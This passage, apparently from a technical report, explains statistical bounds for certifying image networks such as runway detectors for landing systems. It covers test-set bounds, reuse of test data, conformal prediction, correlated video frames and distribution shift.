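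This kind of bound still holds for the randomised network. But its low value comes mostly from performance on new images, so it does not show that the training score alone would have been enough. When a safety argument cites a PAC-Bayes figure, a reviewer should ask how large KL(Q‖π) is and what data was used to build the prior. If the divergence is close to zero, the direct test is simpler, gives a tighter bound, and can cover the fixed network that the team will deploy.

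### Classification and other perception tasks

All the results in the table are for classification, with one correct label per image. MNIST images are only 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are 32 by 32. A runway detector may have to find several objects in an image, or none, and report where they are. A landing system also needs the aircraft's position relative to the runway.

The PAC-Bayes bound can also apply to position estimation and runway detection, because it holds for any loss between 0 and 1. For position estimation, a team could cap the error at 500 metres and divide it by 500. But a gap of 0.02 in this loss is then 10 metres of average error, which may be far too much near the ground. For detection, the team must define one loss per image that combines missed runways, false alarms and badly placed boxes. Treating every box as a separate example would break the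 independence assumption, because boxes in the same image share its weather, light and camera. Göring and colleagues limit their certificate to classification error and leave regression, including position estimation, to future work.

### Adding formal verification

A verifier is a program that can prove statements about a network's output for every input in a region, such as all images that differ from a given one by at most a small amount in each pixel. Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, propose combining such proofs with a generalisation bound. If the network is proved correct throughout a region, all its errors lie outside that region, so test images are needed only to estimate the error rate there.

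If a new image falls in the verified region with known probability p, then about (1 − p)n of n test images fall outside it, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to those. Having fewer images widens the tolerance by a factor of 1/√(1 − p). But the error rate outside the region is weighted by 1 − p in the overall error rate, so the overall gap shrinks to √(1 − p) times its original size.

Walker and Lomuscio's main example has 100 test images, a sample error of 5% and δ = 0.05, which give a one-sided Hoeffding gap of 12.2 percentage points. They find that a verified region with 21% of the probability halves δ if the gap stays the same. They also claim in a table that it halves the bound if δ stays the same, but their own formula reduces the gap only to about 10.9 points, the same 11% reduction as in the calculation above. The team could get the same reduction with 27 more test images, and would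 need a verified region with 75% of the probability to halve the gap.

The proposal is theoretical, since Walker and Lomuscio did not verify a network. They assume the network is fixed before the test sample is drawn, so their bound is closer to a held-out test bound than to a PAC-Bayes bound. In practice p is unknown, and they suggest estimating it by counting how many images from a further sample fall in the region.

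That count could be very low for camera images. Two photographs of the same runway differ slightly in almost every pixel, so a new photograph may seldom fall within the small region that a verifier can handle around an old one. The verifier also proves only that the network's answer stays the same throughout the region, so the team must still justify assuming that the correct answer does too.

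## Bounds from images the network was not trained on

The earlier bounds are wide because the network was trained on the same images used to measure its error. With a test set, the network is fixed before the team scores it, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly and the bound has no capacity term, however many weights the network has. Gerchinovitz and colleagues recommend this as a simple alternative to VC bounds, which they call too conservative in practice. The test images must still be independent draws from the distribution the network will meet in use, which is not easy to arrange.

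### The exact binomial bound

For a fixed network, each test image is like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability p, the true error. The number of mistakes in n images then follows the binomial distribution, which anyone can calculate exactly. Clopper and Pearson used this in 1934 to turn a count of k mistakes into an upper limit on p. The limit is the value of p at which k or fewer mistakes would have probability δ:

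C(n,0)(1 − p)^n + C(n,1)·p·(1 − p)^(n−1) + … + C(n,k)·p^k·(1 − p)^(n−k) = δ

Suppose the network's true error is p. The limit falls below p only when the network makes so few mistakes on the test set that the probability of making that many or fewer is less than δ. Together, these low counts have probability less than δ, so the limit is wrong for at most a fraction δ of test sets.

Suppose the network makes 10 mistakes on 10,000 images. At 95% confidence, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on its error rate is 0.17%. The one-sided Hoeffding inequality gives 1.3%, and the sharper Chernoff inequality, which the compression bounds use, gives 0.20%.

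If the network makes no mistakes, the equation reduces to (1 − p)^n = δ, and the limit is very nearly ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence this is 3/n, often called the rule of three, so 10,000 images without a mistake limit the true error to 0.03%. One mistake raises the limit to about 4.7/n, two to 6.3/n and ten to 17/n. To show that the error is below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 images without a mistake or about 17,000 with ten mistakes. Much smaller error rates become impractical to test this way.

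The team has to fix n beforehand. If it keeps adding images until the limit looks good enough, it has many chances to stop on a result that is good only by luck, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The zero-failure rule also helps with losses that have no upper limit, such as a position error in metres. *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* (Blohm, 2025), a master's thesis at TU Wien, shows that the largest value in a sample is an upper limit for a high quantile. (The printed formula for the sample size lacks a minus sign.) If the worst position error on 3,000 images is 6 metres, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.1% of images from the same distribution have an error above 6 metres. The team does not have to cap the loss, but it does not learn how large the errors above 6 metres are.

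### What each look at the test set costs

Test images are expensive, so teams want to reuse them. If a team compares k finished networks on the same test set, the union bound allots each network a failure probability of δ/k. For the network with 10 mistakes in 10,000, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 0.17% to 0.25% if it was the best of 100, and to just under 0.4% if it was the best of a million. The increase is only logarithmic in k, as for any finite class fixed in advance.

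Developers usually test a network, see its score, change the network and test again. Each new network then depends on the test images through the earlier scores, and this adaptive reuse can be far more damaging than testing a list of networks fixed in advance.

The 1,000 coin-tossing classifiers also provide an extreme case, this time with 10,000 test images. The best classifier gets about 51.6% of these right. The developer checks only whether each classifier scored above half, reverses the answers of those that did not, and lets all 1,000 vote. After the reversals, the classifiers are right on about 50.4% of the test images on average. The vote combines these small advantages and scores about 60% on the test set, but it is still right on only half of new images.

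The union bound has to cover every network the developer could have reached. With yes-or-no answers, each round can lead to two next steps, so 100 rounds can produce about 2^100 networks. The two-sided Hoeffding tolerance for 10,000 images is then 6 percentage points, compared with 2 points for 100 networks fixed in advance. If the developer sees exact scores, each round has 10,001 possible answers and the tolerance grows to 21 points. In both cases the tolerance grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, whereas for networks fixed in advance it grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of networks.

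Dwork and others proposed a "reusable holdout" in 2015 to reduce this problem. The developer has no direct access to the held-out images. Instead, a program compares each new model's scores on the training and held-out sets, adding a little random noise to the comparison. If the two scores are close, the program returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out images. Otherwise it returns a noisy version of the held-out score and deducts one from a budget. The noise ensures that no single image has much influence on the answers, and Dwork and others proved that this limits overfitting to the set as a whole. In a simulation with random labels, repeated use of an ordinary held-out set gave an apparent accuracy of over 60%, while the reusable holdout gave the correct figure of about 50%.

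Certification can use a simpler arrangement, in which an independent body keeps the test images, answers only "pass" or "fail", and stops at the first pass. The developer can continue only after a "fail", so the answers before any given attempt are always the same, whatever the test images are. Ten attempts therefore raise the limit on the error rate no more than testing ten networks fixed in advance. If zero mistakes are required, the limit rises from 3/n for one attempt to 5.3/n for ten. This works only if the developer never learns which images the network got wrong.

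### Have researchers overfitted the popular benchmarks?

Thousands of research teams have tuned networks against the same public test sets for years without any of these protections. Judging by the worst case above, their published scores could be meaningless.

In 2019, Recht and others tested whether developers had been fitting their networks to the quirks of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. They collected new test images for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell on the new images, but the networks ranked in nearly the same order, and a gain of one percentage point on the old test set corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new one. If developers had been fitting the quirks of the old images, the latest gains should have largely vanished on the new ones. Recht and others therefore attributed most of the fall to differences between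 the old and new images.

Yadav and Bottou reconstructed 50,000 MNIST test digits that had never been released. They found that the 10,000 released test digits gave slightly optimistic error rates but still ranked classifiers reliably. Roelofs and others compared public and final scores in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Part of the explanation is that successful networks make many of the same mistakes. If two networks disagree on only 2% of images, the difference between their scores on 10,000 images has a standard deviation of at most 0.14 percentage points. Chance therefore inflates the best score among many such networks much less than it would among the same number of unrelated ones. Developers also try changes they expect to help on any image, whereas the coin-tossing example was designed to exploit the test set.

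These findings are reassuring about rankings, but a certification team needs an absolute error rate. An optimistic bias of 0.1 percentage points hardly matters when the error is 5%, but if a network makes 10 mistakes on 10,000 test images, a bias of that size could mean its true error is double the measured rate. A developer who studies the ten failures and adds similar pictures to the training set may soon reach zero test errors without reducing the true error nearly as much.

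### Setting a detection threshold

A team can also use fresh images to make a small final adjustment to a network whose weights it has frozen. Vapnik's theory becomes useful again here because the hypothesis class now contains only the possible adjustments.

Suppose the frozen network gives every image a score, and the system reports a runway when the score is at least t. The team wants to choose t after looking at 10,000 fresh images of runways. The class of thresholds has VC dimension 1, because a single image can get either label depending on t, but no t accepts the lower-scoring of two images and rejects the other. The VC bound used earlier gives a gap term of 0.039 at δ = 0.05.

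For thresholds there is a sharper result, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. Write F(t) for the true proportion of runway images with scores below t, which is the miss rate at that threshold, and F̂(t) for the proportion in the sample. Then

P( some t has |F̂(t) − F(t)| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The right-hand side of the DKW inequality is the same as in Hoeffding's inequality for one threshold fixed in advance. With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.014 for all thresholds at once, so choosing among infinitely many of them does not loosen the bound. Neighbouring thresholds give the same answer on almost every image, so their sampling errors are correlated. The DKW inequality takes account of this correlation, which the union bound does not use.

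By the formulas in the thesis, DKW has better constants than the bound for a single property, although Blohm describes them as worse. To estimate a probability to within 0.01 at δ = 0.05, the Chernoff bound given there requires about 110,700 examples and DKW about 18,400.

Measuring the false-alarm rate requires a separate sample of images without a runway. If the team also collects 10,000 of these and assigns half of δ to each sample, it knows both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate to within 1.5 percentage points at every threshold. It can then plot one rate against the other and choose any point on the curve.

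A tolerance of 1.4 points is too coarse if the miss rate must be below 0.1%. But the zero-failure rule still works if the team sets t to the lowest score among its n runway images. The miss rate at this threshold can exceed ε only if none of the n scores fell in the lowest fraction ε of the distribution, which has probability (1 − ε)^n. This is the same expression as for a network fixed in advance, so 10,000 runway images again give a limit of 0.03%. However, a single badly lit image can lower t so much that the false-alarm rate becomes unacceptable.

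### Fitting a linear layer

A larger adjustment is to retrain the network's last layer. ResNet-50 turns each image into 2,048 numbers before its final layer. If a team freezes everything up to that point and fits a new linear layer to classify images as "runway" or "no runway", the class of possible classifiers has a VC dimension of 2,049 instead of one in the billions. With a million fresh images and δ = 0.05, the gap term is 0.13.

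This bound is weak, though not vacuous. If the new layer makes no mistakes on the million images, a different form of the bound applies. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes the two cases. Estimating the probability of every set in a class to within ε takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Ensuring that the sample contains at least one example from every set whose probability is at least ε takes a number proportional only to 1/ε. Such a sample is called an ε-net. If each set consists of the images that one classifier gets wrong, then a classifier that makes no mistakes on an ε-net must have a true error below ε. The standard version of this result gives a limit of 4.7% for the linear layer.

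The team could get a much tighter bound by fitting the layer on 900,000 images and testing it on the other 100,000. Hoeffding's one-sided tolerance would then be 0.4 percentage points.

The table shows the two-sided tolerance that 10,000 fresh images support at δ = 0.05, depending on what the team uses them to choose.

| What the team chooses with the 10,000 images | Tolerance |
|---|---|
| Nothing: one finished network | 0.014 |
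| Any detection threshold (DKW inequality) | 0.014 |
| The best of 100 networks fixed in advance | 0.020 |
| A network after 100 rounds of yes-or-no answers | 0.060 |
| A network after 100 rounds of exact scores | 0.21 |
| A linear layer on 2,048 features (VC bound) | 0.82 |

The bounds for the threshold and the linear layer require that the frozen network was not trained on the fresh images, because the hypothesis class must be fixed before those images are used.

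### The VC dimension of a specification

A specification for a network can be much simpler than the network. Blohm applies the VC dimension to a class of specifications instead of a class of networks. Each specification defines a set of situations that violate it. If a sample is an ε-net for these sets and contains no violation of a specification, that specification fails with probability below ε. This holds for every specification in the class at once, so a team can choose one after seeing the sample.

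For a class of VC dimension d, a sample of s independent examples is an ε-net with probability at least 1 − δ if

s ≥ (2 / (ε·ln 2)) · ( ln(1/δ) + d·ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8)) )

Since s appears on both sides of the inequality, a computer has to search for the smallest s that satisfies it. The inequality does not include the number of weights or the number of pixels.

For example, specifications might have the form "whenever the aircraft is closer than b and the network's confidence is at least c, the position error is at most a". This class has three adjustable thresholds and VC dimension at most 3. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the team needs 9,382 independent images. It can then report every combination of a, b and c for which the sample contains no violation. If the team fixed a single combination in advance, it would need only 299 images.

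Blohm's main application is robustness, or how far an image can change before the network's answer changes. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, note that exact methods can prove robustness across all inputs only for networks with up to a few hundred parameters. They describe each image by two numbers: the network's confidence and the size of the smallest change a search program finds that alters the network's answer. A specification then states that predictions with confidence at least κ are robust to changes smaller than ρ. The class of these specifications has VC dimension 2 for any network.

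A specification about predictions with 99.9% confidence could have a tiny violation probability only because such predictions are rare. Blohm and colleagues therefore use the same sample to find the confidence levels that at least a fraction p_min of images reach. At these levels, the proportion of non-robust images among the confident predictions is below ε/p_min.

In the thesis, the settings for the slower verification programs required 21,294 examples and gave a limit of 7.2%. The settings for a faster search required 670,313 examples and gave a limit of 1.4%. The faster search can miss some harmful changes, and its limit covers only those it can find. Blohm compared the limits with results on the standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, and 62 of 64 runs were consistent with them. One of the other two reached 1.9%, a third above the 1.4% limit, although the thesis says that both exceeded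 the limit "only ever slightly". Since each run was judged by the worst of up to about 10,000 confidence levels, one such excess could be due to chance.

The 670,313 examples also came from far fewer original images. Blohm set aside 16% of each training set (9,600 images for MNIST and 8,000 for CIFAR-10) and made further examples by adding random noise to them, giving about 70 or 80 noisy copies of each image. The examples are independent draws from the distribution of such copies, but not from the distribution of all digits or photographs. Blohm acknowledges that they are not truly i.i.d. but argues that the guarantees still fit the test data well.

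This method needs no labels, because the search program only checks whether the network's answer changes. A team can collect hundreds of thousands of unlabelled images cheaply. But the guarantee does not cover correctness, and a network may confidently mistake a motorway for a runway and still give the same answer throughout the search.

Blohm also considers specifications about behaviour over time, such as "from time τ onwards, the speed stays below v". Some that look harmless have infinite VC dimension, such as "at some time before τ, the signal exceeds a", where both τ and a are adjustable. This class can shatter arbitrarily large sets of signals if there is no limit on how often signals can change. The VC dimension becomes finite if each signal is constant except for a limited number of jumps. For a landing system, a team would have to justify that assumption before using the sample-size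 formula for a whole approach.

### Conformal prediction

A team can attach an error margin to each of a network's answers instead of bounding how often the network is wrong. In split conformal prediction, the team chooses the size of this margin using a calibration set of labelled images that were not used in training.

Gerchinovitz and colleagues describe the general method. The team defines prediction sets that grow with a number λ, such as all positions within λ metres of the network's estimate. For each of the n calibration images, it finds the smallest λ for which the set contains the correct answer. It then uses the kth smallest of these n values, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, α is the allowed miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 images and α = 0.05, k is 950.

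The guarantee follows from symmetry. The λ that a new image would need can be ranked together with the other 999 values. If the 1,000 images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. With probability 95%, it is among the lowest 950 and the margin is large enough. Ties can only raise this probability. The argument uses no property of the network. Exchangeability is a slightly weaker condition than i.i.d., because independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable.

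The 95% is an average over calibration sets as well as new images. A team has only one calibration set, and with 999 images the true coverage of its margin typically varies by about 0.7 percentage points around 95%. To be 95% confident that its own coverage is at least 95%, the team can use the 961st value instead of the 950th. That rank comes from the binomial calculation Clopper and Pearson used. In effect, λ is another threshold set on fresh data while the network stays fixed.

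*Conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos and others published in 2024, extends the method from right-or-wrong answers to losses that shrink as λ grows. For a runway detector, λ could be the number of pixels added around a box, and the loss the proportion of the runway left outside it. Let B be the largest possible loss. The team picks the smallest λ for which

(sum of the n calibration losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

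The extra B allows for the worst loss the new image could have. If the team knew the new image's loss, they could use it in place of B and might be able to choose a smaller λ. At that λ, the average loss over all n + 1 images would be at most α, and by symmetry so would the new image's expected loss. The λ the team uses is at least as large, so the new image's expected loss is no higher. With 999 images, α = 0.01 and B = 1, the calibration losses can total at most 9.

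### Conformal boxes around runways

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to two versions of the object detector YOLO. In the paper's landing system, the detector draws a box around the runway, and a second network detects the runway's corners inside that box. If the box cuts off part of the runway, corners may be missing and the position estimate becomes unreliable.

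Zouzou and colleagues trained both detectors on 11,546 synthetic images from LARD, a public collection of landing approaches. On the test set, the detectors scored 96.9% and 98.1% in mean average precision, the usual measure, which counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one enough. When they also required the box to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to 0.8% and 1.3%.

They then enlarged the boxes, either by a fixed number of pixels on each side or in proportion to the box's size, aiming for 70% containment. In the results below, "stretch" is the average factor by which the box's side length grew.

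| Detector and type of margin | Containment | Average margin per side | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels | 1.16 |
| YOLOv5, proportional | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels | 1.13 |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels | 1.13 |
| YOLOv6, proportional | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels | 1.11 |

The correction raised the stricter precision score to between 53% and 57%, and lowered the standard score by only about four points at most. It therefore fixes a fault that the standard score does not detect, with little loss on that score.

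Containment was above the target because Zouzou and colleagues calibrated each side of the box separately and divided α by four. A team could avoid this by calibrating with a single number for each image, the smallest margin that is large enough for all four sides.

A target of 70% is far too low for a landing system, and higher targets require more data. With α divided by four, a 99% target needs at least 399 calibration images, and a 99.9% target needs at least 3,999. The LARD test set that Zouzou and colleagues used contains only 2,315 images. With one number per image, 999 images would be enough for a 99.9% target, but the margin would then be the largest in the calibration set and might be very wide.

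The containment figures also apply only to boxes that the method has paired with a real runway. If the detector misses a runway, there is no box to enlarge, so the team has to bound the miss rate separately.

### Coverage on average

Like the error bounds, conformal coverage is an average over all scenes. If a tenth of approaches happen at dusk, a margin with 95% coverage overall could have 98.3% coverage in daylight but only 65% at dusk.

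A team can calibrate separately for conditions such as dusk or rain if it has enough images of each, but it cannot do this for every individual scene. Vovk and others have shown that without assumptions about the distribution, a method that guarantees coverage for every possible image must usually give uselessly large prediction sets. This is because a rare kind of image may never appear in the calibration data, so the team cannot tell from that data how large the prediction set for it should be.

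The same limit affects the use of conformal prediction as a runtime monitor. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), in a study of vision-based landing, lists it among the methods that discard outputs when they are too uncertain. Discarding outputs changes which images the guarantee has to cover. If the original coverage is 95% and the monitor discards half the images, all the failures could be in the half it keeps, where coverage would then be only 90%. The team would have to fix the monitor first and then measure performance directly on the images it accepts.

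Landing images also vary greatly within a single approach, and the same study considers distances from 3 nautical miles down to 0.08. A fixed margin of 9 pixels is much larger relative to a distant runway than to one that nearly fills the image. Overall coverage could hide poor coverage at either end of this range, so calibrating separately by distance would be a sensible minimum.

### Is the training-set theory still needed?

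For a single finished network with plenty of data, bounds based on the training set seem unnecessary for assurance, since 10,000 fresh images give a limit of 0.17% where the VC bound gives none. Even the tightest PAC-Bayes bounds for image networks are close to held-out tests, because they depend heavily on priors learned from part of the data.

The theory can help developers choose between small model classes before they use up the test set, as with structural risk minimisation for 10, 100 or 1,000 features. It helps much less with deep networks, where a validation set is a more reliable guide because the measures that come from the bounds often fail to predict which network will generalise better.

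A better argument for training-set bounds is that they let the team train on all its data. How much this matters depends on how many images there are. In the MNIST experiments of Nagarajan and Kolter, test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training images. At that rate, setting aside 10,000 images out of a million would raise the error by less than half a percent in relative terms. But a team with only 2,000 real photographs of approaches might have to set aside half of them, which would raise the error by about 35%. Even if the network made no mistakes on those 1,000 images, the upper limit on its error rate would be no lower than 0.3%. A tight training-set bound would be valuable here, but existing ones are loosest when data are scarce.

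The test-set bound also applies only to the exact network that the team tested. If the team later retrains on all its images, including the test set, the new network is probably better but has no guarantee. Every software update that changes the weights also needs a new guarantee, which requires either fresh images or a further share of δ. A bound on the training procedure would cover all these versions, but none is yet tight enough for a large image network. A manufacturer that expects to update its detector every year therefore has to budget for new test images each time.

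## When images are not independent draws from the world of use

A test set of 100,000 runway images may come from only 200 landing approaches, with 500 video frames from each. Successive frames show the same runway in the same light, so a network that misses the runway in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Hoeffding's inequality with n = 100,000 gives a tolerance of 0.4 percentage points at δ = 0.05, but only if each frame is an independent draw from P. For that tolerance to apply in use, P must also be the distribution that the aircraft will meet, and it may not be even when the draws are independent.

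### How many independent images a video is worth

Survey statisticians correct for samples that come in clusters with a factor called the design effect. Write σ² for the variance of the loss on one frame, and ρ for the correlation between the losses on two frames of the same approach. An approach with m frames contains m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different frames, and each pair adds ρσ² to the variance of the total loss, which is therefore

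mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the frames were independent, the variance of their sum would be mσ². Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. The effective sample size is the number of images divided by the design effect. With m = 500 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 150.7, so the 100,000 frames carry about as much information as 660 independent images. If the true error is 2%, the standard deviation of the sample error is 0.54 percentage points, compared with 0.04 if all the frames were independent.

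Extra frames from the same approaches add almost nothing, as the table shows for ρ = 0.3.

| Approaches | Frames from each | Total frames | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 541 |
| 200 | 500 | 100,000 | 664 |
| 200 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 666 |
| 400 | 250 | 100,000 | 1,321 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 100,000 | 6,369 |

A team that labels 10 frames per approach instead of 500 keeps about four fifths of the information for a fiftieth of the labelling cost. It would do better to spend the savings on more flights.

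The correlation ρ is between the network's mistakes, so it can be low even when two frames look almost identical, as when a flickering detector finds the runway in one and loses it in the other. ρ therefore has to be estimated for each network, and it can't be estimated if the network makes no mistakes on the test set. In that case, the team can count approaches instead of frames. If none of the 200 approaches contains a mistake, and the approaches are independent, the zero-failure rule limits the share of approaches with any mistake to 1.5%. Applying the same rule to 100,000 frames as if they were independent would give a limit of 0.003% of frames.

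The design effect also corrects only the variance. Putting the effective sample size of 660 into Hoeffding's inequality gives a tolerance of 5.3 points, but no theorem supports that figure. A valid version treats the average loss over each approach as one observation between 0 and 1, and with 200 approaches the tolerance is 9.6 points. Even this assumes that the approaches are independent, which is doubtful if the team flew all of them at ten airports in one week.

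### Splitting by site

The same resemblance can spoil the separation between training and test images. Suppose a team shuffles its 100,000 frames and sets aside a random fifth for testing. Each approach then has about 400 frames in the training set and 100 in the test set. For nearly every test frame, the training set contains one taken a fraction of a second earlier. A lookup table that copies the label of the most similar training frame would therefore score almost perfectly, but it might fail at every new airport.

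The remedy is to assign whole groups of images to either the training set or the test set. The right group depends on the claim. If the system will land only at 30 listed airports, the team can train on all 30 and hold out whole days. If it must work at airports absent from the data, the team has to hold out whole airports, and the number of airports limits what the test can show. With 20 held-out airports and no failures at any of them, the upper limit on the share of airports where the network would fail the same test is 14%, however many frames the team filmed at each. This limit holds only if the 20 are a random selection from the airports where the system will be used.

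Calibration images for conformal prediction need to be grouped the same way, because 500 frames from an old approach and one frame from a new approach are not exchangeable.

### Bounds for sequences that slowly forget

A recording from a camera that runs all day has no obvious division into independent pieces. Learning theorists usually assume instead that the sequence mixes, meaning that images far apart in time are nearly independent. The coefficient β(a) measures the dependence that remains across a gap of a images. It is the most that the probability of any event could change if the images before the gap and those after it were replaced by two independent sequences with the same distributions as the originals.

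Bin Yu turned this into a method in 1994. As *Contrastive learning of strong-mixing continuous-time stochastic processes* (2021) describes it, the method cuts the sequence into 2μ blocks and relies on alternate blocks being nearly independent of one another. The ordinary bound then applies to the μ alternate blocks, with a small extra failure probability. Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, used blocks to prove the first Rademacher complexity bounds for such data.

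*Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) keeps B widely spaced "anchor" examples and treats them as independent, which adds at most (B − 1) times the mixing coefficient for that spacing to the failure probability. Suppose the coefficient for a spacing of a frames is β(a) = exp(−a/100), so that at ten frames per second the dependence falls by a factor of e every ten seconds. If the team keeps every thousandth frame of a 100,000-frame recording, which lasts almost three hours, it has 100 anchors, and the extra failure probability is at most 99 × exp(−10), or about 0.45%. Hoeffding's tolerance for 100 examples is 13.6 points.

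Weather stays correlated for longer than camera images do. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives effective sample sizes for conditions that switch according to a Markov chain, in which tomorrow's state depends only on today's. If a clear day turns to fog the next day with probability 0.1 and a foggy day clears with probability 0.3, the dependence after k days shrinks like 0.6^k, where 0.6 is the second eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities. Days 15 apart are close to independent, so a year of daily flights at one airport yields about 24 nearly independent draws of the weather.

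Later work reduces this loss under extra conditions. For the square loss, which suits position estimates, *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (2024) avoids dividing the sample size by the mixing time in the leading term of the bound. *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* (2023) adds the mixing time to the required number of examples instead of multiplying by it. If learning from independent examples required 10,000 of them and the mixing time were 1,000 frames, the requirement would be about 11,000 frames instead of 10 million, ignoring constants. But the result holds only if the training error is very small on all but a few examples, the data are essentially low-dimensional, and the process satisfies a stronger form of mixing than β-mixing.

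Generalisation bounds for mixing sequences help little with runway video. The basic theory requires a stationary sequence, in which every frame has the same distribution, but the runway grows in the image throughout an approach. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2017) extend the bounds to non-stationary sequences, but a team would still have to justify a value for the mixing coefficients, which can't be derived from the camera. When the data come from separate flights, it is simpler and safer to treat each flight as a block.

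### A bound for a different distribution

Suppose now that the draws are independent but come from the wrong place. A team labels images from summer flights, the source distribution S, and wants to know the error on winter flights, the target distribution T. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every f in the class satisfies

R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + ½·d(S, T) + λ

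where R_S and R_T are the true errors under the two distributions. The quantity d is the HΔH-divergence, named after H, their symbol for the hypothesis class. Half of it has a simple meaning. Take any two functions in the class and compare how often they disagree in summer with how often they disagree in winter. The largest difference over all such pairs is ½·d. The last term, λ, is the lowest value of R_S + R_T that a single function in the class can reach.

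The proof needs only the triangle inequality for errors. Let f* be the function that reaches λ.

1. When f is wrong on a winter image, either f* is wrong on it too or the two disagree. So R_T(f) is at most R_T(f*) plus their disagreement rate in winter.
2. That rate is at most their disagreement rate in summer plus ½·d, by the definition of d.
3. When f and f* disagree on a summer image, at least one of them is wrong. So the summer rate is at most R_S(f) + R_S(f*).
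4. Adding up gives R_S(f) + ½·d + R_S(f*) + R_T(f*), and the last two terms are λ.

If the summer error is 1%, disagreement rates shift by at most 5 points, and λ = 2%, then the winter error is at most 8%.

The team can estimate the source error from its labelled summer images and the divergence from unlabelled images of both seasons. Being able to estimate the divergence was the main advance, because the usual distances between distributions cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples without further assumptions. For the linear classifier on 10 features, however, the theorem as printed adds a correction of 0.60 for using 10,000 unlabelled images from each season. The lemma behind the theorem allows a correction half that size, which still adds 30 percentage points to the error bound.

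For a large network, the problem is the size of the divergence. The architecture that detects runways can usually be trained to detect snow. Suppose one setting of its weights flags 90% of winter images and 10% of summer images, and another always answers "no". These two functions disagree on exactly the flagged images, so their disagreement rate is 80 percentage points higher in winter, and the bound on the winter error exceeds 80%. A more restricted class of functions would have a smaller divergence, but it would probably also lack a function that does well in both seasons, which would make λ larger.

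Nobody can estimate λ without labels from the target domain. An engineer may be confident that one good detector could handle both seasons, and may well be right, but the safety argument then relies on a judgement about λ rather than a measurement. If the team can get even 1,000 independent labelled images from winter, Hoeffding's inequality gives the winter error to within 4.3 percentage points, without using λ or a divergence term.

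### What no algorithm can do without target labels

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) showed that, in general, even an algorithm that uses the unlabelled winter images cannot remove the need for either of the two extra terms, even under covariate shift. Covariate shift is the common assumption that the mix of images changes but the correct label for any given image does not.

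Their first example can be told with brightness, measured in fine steps, as the only feature. Source pictures occur only at odd steps and none of them shows a runway, while target pictures occur only at even steps and all of them show one. Each brightness has one fixed label, so covariate shift holds. Any brightness interval contains nearly the same share of both distributions, so the divergence for threshold classifiers is close to zero. Yet the best classifier on the source is wrong on almost all of the target. Only the λ term reflects this failure, with a value close to 1.

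The proof covers every algorithm by comparing two worlds with the same source data and the same unlabelled target images. In one world all the target images show runways, and in the other none do. The algorithm receives identical information in both, and the errors of any function it returns add up to 100% across the two worlds. In at least one world, the error is therefore at least 50% with probability at least one half. A similar construction works when λ is small but the divergence is not. Covariate shift with only one of these two quantities small therefore cannot guarantee a low target error. If both are small, they suffice without assuming covariate shift.

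These worlds are artificial, since real runways do not vanish when a picture gets one step brighter. But the theorems show that a team relying on such smoothness must state it as an assumption. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that, even under strong assumptions, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, and the number of possible camera images is enormous. In some settings, though, most of the examples can be unlabelled ones from the target.

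One popular approach trains the network so that its internal features look the same in both seasons. This makes the measurable divergence small, but it can make the unmeasured part worse. Suppose half of the summer images show a runway and only a tenth of the winter images do. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both seasons, the network answers "runway" at the same rate r in both. Its summer error is at least |0.5 − r| and its winter error at least |0.1 − r|, so the two errors total at least 40%. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proves a general lower bound of this kind and concludes that such methods are "fundamentally flawed" when the share of each label differs between source and target.

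### ImageNet, collected twice

The cleanest measurement of how large such shifts are in practice comes from the re-collected ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets mentioned earlier, whose makers tried to avoid any shift. For ImageNet, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, took 10,000 images from Flickr, as before, uploaded in a similar period to the originals. They showed each candidate to at least ten paid annotators in a copy of the original labelling task, and matched the new images to the old by selection frequency, the fraction of annotators who agreed that a picture shows its class. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the original.

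Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Test set | Original accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet (best on the original images) | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
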